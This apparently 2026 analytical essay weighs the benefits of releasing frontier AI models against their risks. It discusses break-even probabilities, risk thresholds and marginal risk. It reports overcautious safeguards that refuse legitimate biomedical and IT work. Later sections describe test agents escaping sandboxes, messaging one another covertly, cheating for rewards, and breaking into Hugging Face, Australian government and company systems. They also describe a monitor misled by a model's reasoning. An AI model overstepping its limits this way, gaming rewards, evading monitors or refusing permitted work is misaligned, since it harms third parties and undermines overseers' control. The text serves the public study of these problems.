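People in the dispute assign very different values to *p*. Huang puts it at zero for the years to 2030, so he would always release. Hubinger's estimate is more than 10% within a decade. Spread equally over fifty releases, that would be about 0.2% per release, twice the break-even point. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models Anthropic offered in the summer of 2025 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of the report's internal reviewers. His own estimate is consistent with that finding because it covers models that don't exist yet.

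The size of the loss is also open to dispute. Many in the stricter camp count future generations among the victims. If that made the catastrophe a hundred times worse, the break-even point would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

A deeper disagreement is over whether anyone can know *p*. Suppose half the experts say 0.01%, half say 1%, and nobody can tell who is right. The higher guess pulls the average up to about 0.5%, five times the break-even point, so the release would not be worth the risk. Not knowing *p* is therefore a reason for caution. But this reasoning can block almost anything, since somebody can always offer a more frightening guess. The same reasoning also applies to waiting. If holding the model back carried a 0.1% chance of an equally large loss, such as the lasting concentration of power that Altman fears, releasing it would be worthwhile as long as *p* was below about 0.2%.

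For these reasons, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as a poor tool where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. One alternative it discusses is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Instead of relying on a single estimate, planners test each option against many plausible futures and prefer one that does tolerably in most of them. Such methods have not yet been tested much on decisions about frontier AI.

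Some people think the risk of a catastrophe should never be weighed against benefits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of "red lines" for AI to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. Under such an ethic, an army may not torture a prisoner even if that would shorten the war. Altman's instruction not to accept "the really catastrophic risk" sounds like such a constraint. But taken literally, it would forbid every release for which *p* is above zero, and nobody can show that *p* is zero.

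Red lines work better for actions than for probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have both resolved never to let their models help design a plague, whatever the promised benefit. But a company can avoid all risk of causing a disaster only by closing, so it still has to weigh risks below the level it considers intolerable against the benefits.

### Who benefits, who is harmed and who agreed

Adding up benefits and harms obscures who gets which. If a model saves a million office workers ten minutes a day and helps a thief empty a pensioner's account with a cloned voice, the total benefit may far outweigh the harm, but the pensioner is still ruined. A defender of the release can reply that most people are both users and possible victims, and that the winners can compensate the losers. For example, a government could tax AI companies to compensate fraud victims. This is a good answer for stolen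 money if the victims are actually paid, but not for deaths.

The people at risk also did not consent. Someone who chooses not to use ChatGPT still can't opt out of scam calls or a pandemic. Societies never get the agreement of everyone a decision might hurt, so the usual justification for imposing a risk is that an elected government accepted it on everybody's behalf, as with motorways and power stations. But Congress had still passed no law dealing with AI in October 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted, so in practice company leaders choose how much risk strangers bear. Lack of consent also counts against a halt, because patients waiting for a cure didn't agree to a delay.

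### Cars, medicines and aircraft

Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and few people want to ban them. Comparing AI to cars works well for bounded harms like fraud. Car crashes and fraud both happen as many separate incidents that governments can count, and safety measures bring the numbers down. The comparison fails for catastrophes, because no car crash can kill everyone and statistics on past crashes can't be used to estimate how likely an unprecedented disaster is.

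The comparison between AI models and medicines is weaker than it first seems. Patients accept a drug's side effects for the sake of their own health, after volunteers have tried the drug in trials and a regulator has had the power to refuse it. In most places, AI companies can release a model without trials or a regulator's approval, and many of the people it harms never use it.

The comparison with aviation gives the most support to stricter rules. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, said in September, according to ABC News. Defenders of iterative deployment can rightly point out that airliners became safe because engineers learned from decades of crashes. But that is a good reason to tolerate only failures that the engineers and nearly everyone else survive and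 can learn from.

### Risk thresholds

Unlike AI, aviation also has a numerical *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely a given harm may be before an activity must stop or change. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators generally have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The break-even point in the invented example, about 1 in 1,000 per release, is ten times the upper British limit. The comparison is loose because one figure is per release and the other is per year of running a plant, but the accident in the example is also far worse.

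AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. These thresholds are attractive because a company can test whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, but can't count how many novices will try. However, a capability shows only that harm is possible. The likelihood of harm depends on who gets access, what they want and which defences they meet. A model offered only to vetted laboratories could create a very different risk from an equally capable model offered to everybody.

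*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies had published by late 2025 against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve got less than 25% for defining an acceptable level of risk, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, if a company never writes down how much risk it accepts, outsiders can't tell when it starts accepting more.

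The companies also tend to judge each danger separately. A model could fall just under the limits for biology, hacking and sabotage without anyone asking whether the three risks together were too high. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks often omit this combined risk or don't explain how to calculate it.

### Marginal risk

Companies often argue that releasing a model is acceptable because it adds little to the harm that is already possible. This added harm is called *marginal risk*. The argument is sensible up to a point, since withholding a model that gives criminals nothing new prevents no crimes, but its conclusion depends on what counts as "already possible".

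Suppose criminals would carry out 100 large frauds a year without AI and 120 with the models already on sale, and a new model would raise this to 126. Its marginal risk is 26 frauds compared with a world without AI, but only 6, or 5%, compared with the models already on sale. If every later model also added 5%, twenty such releases would raise the yearly total from 120 to about 318, although each company could truthfully say that its model had changed little.

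*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in total risk. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the boiling frog, which doesn't notice the water getting hotter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Because percentages can mislead in this way, a company should state the increase in absolute terms.

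Researchers can estimate the baseline for cyberattacks from historical frequencies and case studies, then ask experts how AI would change it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this procedure but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. No AI system could escape before capable ones existed, so a model's risk of escaping can look small only in comparison with other dangerous models.

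The safety frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic allow such comparisons with rivals. If every company also counts the models it expects from competitors, each can justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will too. A fixed baseline, such as the world before ChatGPT, would prevent this. But it would also hold a company responsible for a general rise in danger that it couldn't reverse alone, which is a good reason for governments to set the limit for the whole industry.

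### When the two companies tested each other's models

Most trade-offs between harm and benefit happen in ordinary use, each time a model answers or refuses. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two *reasoning models*, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so the tests could run.

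OpenAI (2025) asked the models for facts about real people and short factual questions, without web search. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. They made very few false statements about people, largely because they refused so often. o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more errors. On the short questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models.

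Claude was therefore no more accurate when it did answer. It gave fewer answers, both right and wrong. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Answering everything makes sense in a pub quiz, but a nurse checking a dose would rather get no answer than a wrong one. Most of these refusals cited a lack of knowledge, so they are weak evidence of how Anthropic weighs danger. Among the exceptions, Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to name the building where a well-known YouTuber got married, although Opus 4 named it.

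Anthropic's misuse tests are more relevant. Its researchers simulated users with plainly harmful aims and gave the models instructions that encouraged compliance. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would give detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. A direct request was usually enough for the two GPT models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. Claude Opus 4 resisted misuse better, though not always. The most robust model was o3, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), so OpenAI's models differed from one another at least as much as they differed from Anthropic's.

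OpenAI's reasoning models also scored better than Claude in OpenAI's tests of *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting a model to ignore its training. Some of that gap came from the automatic grader. In one test, a landlord who disliked families, old people and disabled people asked what he could legally tell tenants instead of saying so. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and reminded him of his duties under the Fair Housing Act. The grader counted this as a failure, though many people would think it better than a refusal.

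OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions. The tests were deliberately difficult, each company knew its own models better than the other's, and the scenarios were mostly unlike normal use. The models are also several generations old. The exercise best supports the conclusion that both companies' models would sometimes help with serious misuse without the outer safeguards, which makes those safeguards important.

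### Refusals in 2026

Since then, Anthropic's outer safeguards have become much stricter, and several independent tests have measured the downsides. The downsides mostly affect biology, medicine and security, where harmless work resembles dangerous work.

*BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on high-risk biological prompts that a model should refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused 96.4% of them, the highest rate, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Anthropic had concentrated its protection on its most capable models, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%.

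Safeguards can do poorly at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests, written in sets of three that differed only in the target. One set asked for a protein that would bind tightly to an ordinary human protein, then to one from tuberculosis bacteria, then to a bacterial toxin. All three requests could be legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin may be the start of an antidote. Given identical prompts, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Using a model through Anthropic's service multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 21.

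The researchers then scored how well each model distinguished the riskier requests from the harmless ones. They subtracted the share of harmless requests a model refused from the share of risky ones it refused, so a model that refused everything would score zero. Grok 4.20, made by Musk's xAI, scored best, though it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, and its extra caution did not make it better at catching risky requests, at least on this test. Almost all of its refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests a filter or a set response more than a judgment about each case.

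The clearest example is Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 model, with extra safeguards. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that it refused nearly every case in a set of rare-disease diagnoses. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none, and put the right disease first in 21% to 28% of cases. Anthropic's documentation said that an older model would take over whenever the safeguards blocked a question, but this never happened in these tests. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes other independent testers who couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused prompts or passed them to the older, weaker model.

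*GlobeBench* (2026) found the same pattern in a test of how well 20 models can simulate environments in text. Four Claude models accounted for all 3,696 refusals that came from a provider's safeguards. Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Opus 5 refused 64%, although newer versions of both refused less. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters can block harmless work, such as routine IT administration, because it sets them with a safety margin.

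OpenAI's models sometimes refuse more requests than Anthropic's. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the coding prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 18.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 1.3%. Refusal rates depend heavily on the subject and the model, so no single figure can rank the two companies.

These results support part of Altman's argument by showing that strict safeguards take useful answers away from people with good reasons to ask. They are also in tension with Anthropic's own view that unhelpfulness does harm. But the tests don't measure what the safeguards prevent. Thousands of wrongly refused diagnoses might be acceptable if Anthropic's filters stopped one serious biological attack, but not if they stopped none, and these tests can't show which is true.

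### One borderline request

Filters handle some cases before they reach the model. In the rest, the model follows its training, which OpenAI bases on the Model Spec and Anthropic on Claude's constitution. Suppose an adult asks, without giving a reason, how much of a common painkiller is dangerous.

Under the Model Spec, the request breaks no firm limit, so the response depends on the developer's instructions. The developer of an app for hospital staff may have asked for full technical answers, while the developer of a homework app may have ruled them out. Without such instructions, the model starts from what the user seems to want. Respect for human agency favours a straight answer, and harm minimisation and care favour adding what to do after an overdose and watching for signs of distress.

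Anthropic wants Claude to imagine everyone who might send the same question about a painkiller dose. Most are parents, carers or people with a bad headache, and a few are in despair. The worst outcome is a death, but each answer puts only one person at risk, and the safe limit is printed on the packet. The best answer for the whole group is probably to give that limit, say whom to call in an emergency and mention where to find help.

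The two replies would be nearly the same, but they might differ if the user added, "I'm a nurse." Under OpenAI's approach, the model would treat that as a clue to what this person wants. Under Anthropic's, it would imagine everyone who might send the message, now including many nurses and a few people who have learned that claiming to be one gets better answers. If the user had written earlier that nobody would miss them, both models should stop treating the question as a request for facts. They also shouldn't leave the decision to the user, as they reasonably could with an angry email.

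### The suicide lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT failed their son in this kind of conversation. He was 16 when he died in April 2025. In August they sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, confirmed his suicidal thoughts and helped him write a suicide note, as Techzine reported. OpenAI acknowledged that the case was serious and said that its newer model, GPT-5, was better equipped for mental health crises. That November, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

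The families' claims are allegations, and a court has to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. But the danger they describe extended beyond ChatGPT. In tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published that August, models from both companies sometimes agreed with simulated users' delusions.

Altman discussed the problem with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025. He reckoned that about 15,000 people take their own lives each week. If 10% of them use ChatGPT, some 1,500 a week may have talked to it and still died. "Maybe we could have said something better," he said, according to *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* (Roytburg, 2025). The figure is an estimate, and it can't show how many of those people mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, how many it made worse, or how many others are alive because it talked them out of suicide. This is again a problem of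 marginal risk, and nobody has measured the baseline.

He wanted different rules for adults and children. He thought ChatGPT should treat adults "like adults" and give them wide freedom to explore ideas. He could imagine it telling a terminally ill adult that assisted dying was an option where the law allows it, though he thought ChatGPT should be neither for nor against the practice. If a minor talked seriously about suicide and OpenAI couldn't reach the parents, the company might call the authorities. He said this was not a final position and would conflict with privacy. A few days later, in a post on OpenAI's website, he put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

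The distinction between children and adults answers the objection about consent fairly well, since children can't accept a risk as adults can. But it requires knowing who is a child, and OpenAI can often only guess. It also does little for an adult in a crisis, who may be less able to make the free choice that Altman wants to respect.

These deaths are a bounded harm in the sense that they don't threaten society as a whole, although nothing can repair the loss to a family. But even if such a harm is small enough to accept in principle, Altman's argument covers only risks "that we understand", and in 2025 OpenAI did not understand this one well or know how large it was. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT before the company had worked out whom to call when a child was in danger.

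### What would settle it

Better data would settle much of the disagreement about bounded harms. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how many requests their safeguards block and estimate, from a checked sample, how many of those were harmless. Controlled trials can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task compared with a web search. Researchers could also follow people at risk of suicide, comparing those who use chatbots with similar people who don't.

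A clean record is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. If each release carried a 0.1% risk of disaster, there would still be a 95% chance of fifty releases passing without one, so a clean record of that length barely distinguishes a 0.1% risk from none. Near misses are more informative because they happen more often. If a company wrote down in advance how often it expected a model to break out of a test environment or get past a safeguard, outsiders could compare the forecast with what happened. If the forecast was badly wrong, the company would have little reason to trust its estimate of the risk of disaster.

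Even with a reliable estimate of the risk, people would still have to decide how much risk is worth taking and whether any benefit could justify it. Britain decided how much risk to accept from nuclear power by having a public regulator set and publish the limits.

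## Whether accepted risks stay bounded: withheld models and break-ins

Altman's rule is to accept risks "that we understand". To follow it, developers have to know in advance what could go wrong and roughly how bad it could be. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Both companies already knew their models were skilled hackers, but they misjudged what the models would do with that skill and how well the tests would contain them.

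### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

The agents reached the internet anyway and began leaving each other messages. Some then went looking for answers in the systems of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the tool OpenAI uses to detect intruders. ABC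 News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700.

The agents did all this to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept going for days without improving their scores. Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and dropped out. One hesitated because nobody had authorised it to touch Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

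OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to delete the messages, but its leaders didn't know how much the agents had been cooperating. Testing resumed, and within days the agents were exchanging messages again.

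Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and OpenAI linked this to the intrusion a day later. OpenAI tested its latest monitoring system on the records and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### The two-week pause

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. It then restored each kind of work separately once better protection was in place. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it had also shut down and encrypted the research model mainly responsible for the break-in, a model it had never planned to release.

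In the narrower pause that attracted the most attention, OpenAI stopped *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had good reason to choose this stage, because investigators found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run, and that some had received rewards after cheating. OpenAI thinks this may have taught the model to do the same in the hacking tests. It now gives models credit for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and it has set clearer rules on who can halt a test.

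OpenAI's other stated reason for slowing down was that Astra might receive a Critical rating for hacking. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, instead of setting the length of a delay in advance. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees they will take that time. It adds that several leaders of OpenAI's safety work had recently left.

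Anthropic had slowed some of its own work before any of this came out. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month because staff were creating tasks faster than they could check them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as being impossible or easy to cheat on. The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic suspects the freeze prevented worse incidents, but it didn't prevent every incident.

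### Australian government systems

The break-ins in Australia did less damage but are more troubling in one way, because nobody had told the models to hack anything. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate statistics, file names and parts of internal program files, and that the company found no evidence of access to patients' records. Another OpenAI model obtained unpublished summary figures from a fire-history service in New South Wales, probably also in June.

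OpenAI discovered both cases while searching its old records after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. State officials learned about the fire data on 1 October.

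Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long". He also said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted it should have handled its response better. It promised stronger safeguards and offered to help work out how developers and governments should report such incidents.

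### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Within a day, it found three break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. All three happened in exercises built by a contractor, Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a made-up company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

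- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Over four runs it took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems.
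- **An unreleased research model** got into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. An OpenAI model had also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's exercises, again because the site shared a name with the fictional target.

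At first Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models, and was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped on its own. In September it withdrew much of this assessment. When its researchers replayed the newest model's run from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. The researchers also edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. This made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had inferred too much about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

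Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuit of a task and *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It had described milder forms of both faults in its published accounts of earlier models, but its pre-release tests did not show that they could be this severe. This is a difficult case for Altman's rule, because Anthropic knew what kind of faults its models had and still underestimated the possible damage.

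Tests can easily miss rare failures. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July came from six runs out of 141,006. At that rate, a safety test with 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including at least one such run. The rate was presumably higher among the runs that really had internet access, but Anthropic hadn't been testing for that mistake.

Anthropic briefly stopped its internal hacking tests, stopped its contractors' tests for longer, and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A new program blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and they must tell the model which systems it may access.

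In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for newer models. This is a large improvement, but 30% is still high for a kind of test that companies run thousands of times. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

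### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, began a similar exercise on 25 July. The models had to break into three connected simulated networks. This time the institute deliberately gave them internet access, because real attackers can download tools. It named some systems as out of bounds but did not explain what the models could do on the open internet.

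It later counted 19 events outside the permitted area. OpenAI (2026) reported that two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. In one, Sol used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it put attack code meant for the simulated network on a publicly accessible server, but the set-up did not work. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

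The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They found no resulting harm and said Mythos 5 had not escaped its test environment, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The institute stopped the related tests. OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, and Anthropic's new rules for testers were partly a response to this case.

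### How long the break-ins went unnoticed

| Break-in | When it happened | When somebody noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Medicare statistics | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, searching old records |
| New South Wales fire statistics | Probably June | By 1 October | OpenAI, searching old records |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, searching old records |
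| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, searching old records |
| British test | From 25 July | 28 July | UK AI Security Institute |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was the first to notice any of these break-ins while it was happening. Hugging Face and the British institute each took a few days to notice. The early Opus 4.6 case went undetected for about seven months. In July Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed anything.

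The number of cases doesn't show which company did better, because the two used different methods and each decided for itself what was serious enough to report. OpenAI says it reviewed billions of test and training runs. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million records and had Claude check the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic says it found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", but that statement doesn't cover less severe ones.

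They also disclosed their findings at different speeds. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the 23-page report that Hugging Face, the victim, published in July with OpenAI's brief update. OpenAI published a full technical report a month later, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation on the same day. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its cases too. Meta has reported a break-in by one of its models. A developer that has reported none may contain its models well, or it may not have searched its records.

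### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said the model was powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that defenders could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything as capable. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that most companies with access used the model to look for flaws in their own systems. The US National Security Agency was testing it too, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

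Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and suggested that some people had long wanted to keep AI in fewer hands. Other critics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, or that it wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on Mythos's answers.

Anthropic could have had any of these motives and still sincerely worried about hacking. A restricted launch does advertise a model's power, as OpenAI's critics had said about GPT-2. But OpenAI restricted a hacking model of its own that same month, offering GPT-5.4-Cyber only to users it had vetted. It also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five English-speaking countries. The summer's break-ins showed that models from both companies could get into real systems even when nobody wanted them to. Anthropic's claim about the danger has therefore held up well, but that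 doesn't show why the company acted on it.

Despite the restriction, a small group from a private online forum reportedly got access to the model on the day of the announcement and kept using it, though not for hacking. Anthropic investigated a report that the group had got in through an outside supplier's systems. In June it publicly released a version of its strongest model with more safeguards, and an Anthropic executive called that launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

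### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI chose to restrict GPT-5.4-Cyber, as it had with GPT-2. It also chose to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking. OpenAI initially limited access to selected organisations when it launched Astra in September, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

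OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because government officials asked it to. In June, an export-control order forced Anthropic to take two models offline. These cases are evidence of what the government feared, but weak evidence of how cautious the companies are.

Outside pressure may influence even a company's own choices. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the Astra delay. But the administration was then working out how to evaluate models before release, so OpenAI had a reason to look careful. It had also just admitted that its models had broken into another company.

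These restrictions protect people from what customers might do with a model, but much less from what the model does inside the company. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be offered to customers.

### Useful lessons or late discoveries

Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* reports that shortly before Astra's release, Altman said AI companies were "sailing in unknown waters" but that "it has all gone quite well so far". There is a reasonable case for this. Nobody is known to have died or suffered lasting harm in the break-ins, and the models were mostly trying to finish a narrow task. They also had fewer safeguards than the public versions. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in its tests.

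Developers also learned from one another. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed its break-in, and Fortune (2026) reports that both companies have since built similar monitoring tools. Iterative deployment is supposed to produce this kind of learning through public release, but most of the lessons here came from tests.

But the limits on the damage were often outside the developers' control. Hugging Face happened to have good detection. The agents were looking for test answers, but they had enough access at OpenAI to do much more harm if they had tried to delete data or hide. OpenAI had assumed its test environment would contain the agents, and learned that it didn't after they had got out. Anthropic had made the same assumption about Irregular's environments. OpenAI now describes the Hugging Face break-in as a "warning shot" and says it shows that loss of control is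 possible with today's models.

Both readings fit part of the evidence. The companies have been fairly good at recognising dangerous abilities in advance. Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw that it could be a powerful tool for hackers, and OpenAI saw the same in Astra. The companies have been much worse at predicting what their models will do with those abilities when nobody is watching closely. Altman's rule is therefore easier to apply to misuse than to loss of control. A developer can test whether a model could help a criminal and decide who gets to use it, but can't yet reliably test whether the model will stay within its instructions.

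## Who should control access and who should make the rules

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its leaders chose the few dozen organisations that could use it. OpenAI's leaders made the same kind of choice about GPT-5.4-Cyber. Both companies say a handful of firms should not keep this power permanently. They disagree about how widely to spread it and how much of it to give to governments.

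### One laboratory in San Francisco

Kanchwala reports in *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits* that Altman told Politico in October that there was "a lot of daylight" between the two companies on regulation. In the same interview, Altman rejected the idea that one lab should hold AI and share out the gains. In *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed translation, he speaks only of a camp in San Francisco, but the summary by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 treats this as a description of Anthropic.

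Amodei takes close to the opposite view in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, where he worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He mentions the East India Company as a firm that took on some state powers, and he wants outside checks on companies like his own. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he wants governments to raise taxes, possibly on AI companies, and pay people an income. Elected governments, rather than a laboratory, would then distribute the gains. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he told CBS in September that he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI, and that he suggested joint governance instead of leaving it to the government alone.

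In October, Altman described three possible endgames for AI to his staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The leading labs might merge, an international body might inspect them as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programmes, or one company might get far enough ahead to stop everyone else. He named the single-company plan after Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than Anthropic, and opposed it, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). He preferred the international body, but said OpenAI couldn't let itself fall behind in the meantime.

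Anthropic's conduct supports the charge more than Amodei's writing does. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and in July it refused to endorse such models, SiliconANGLE reports. Everyone who uses Claude therefore depends on Anthropic's permission, but people who use OpenAI's strongest models depend on OpenAI in the same way.

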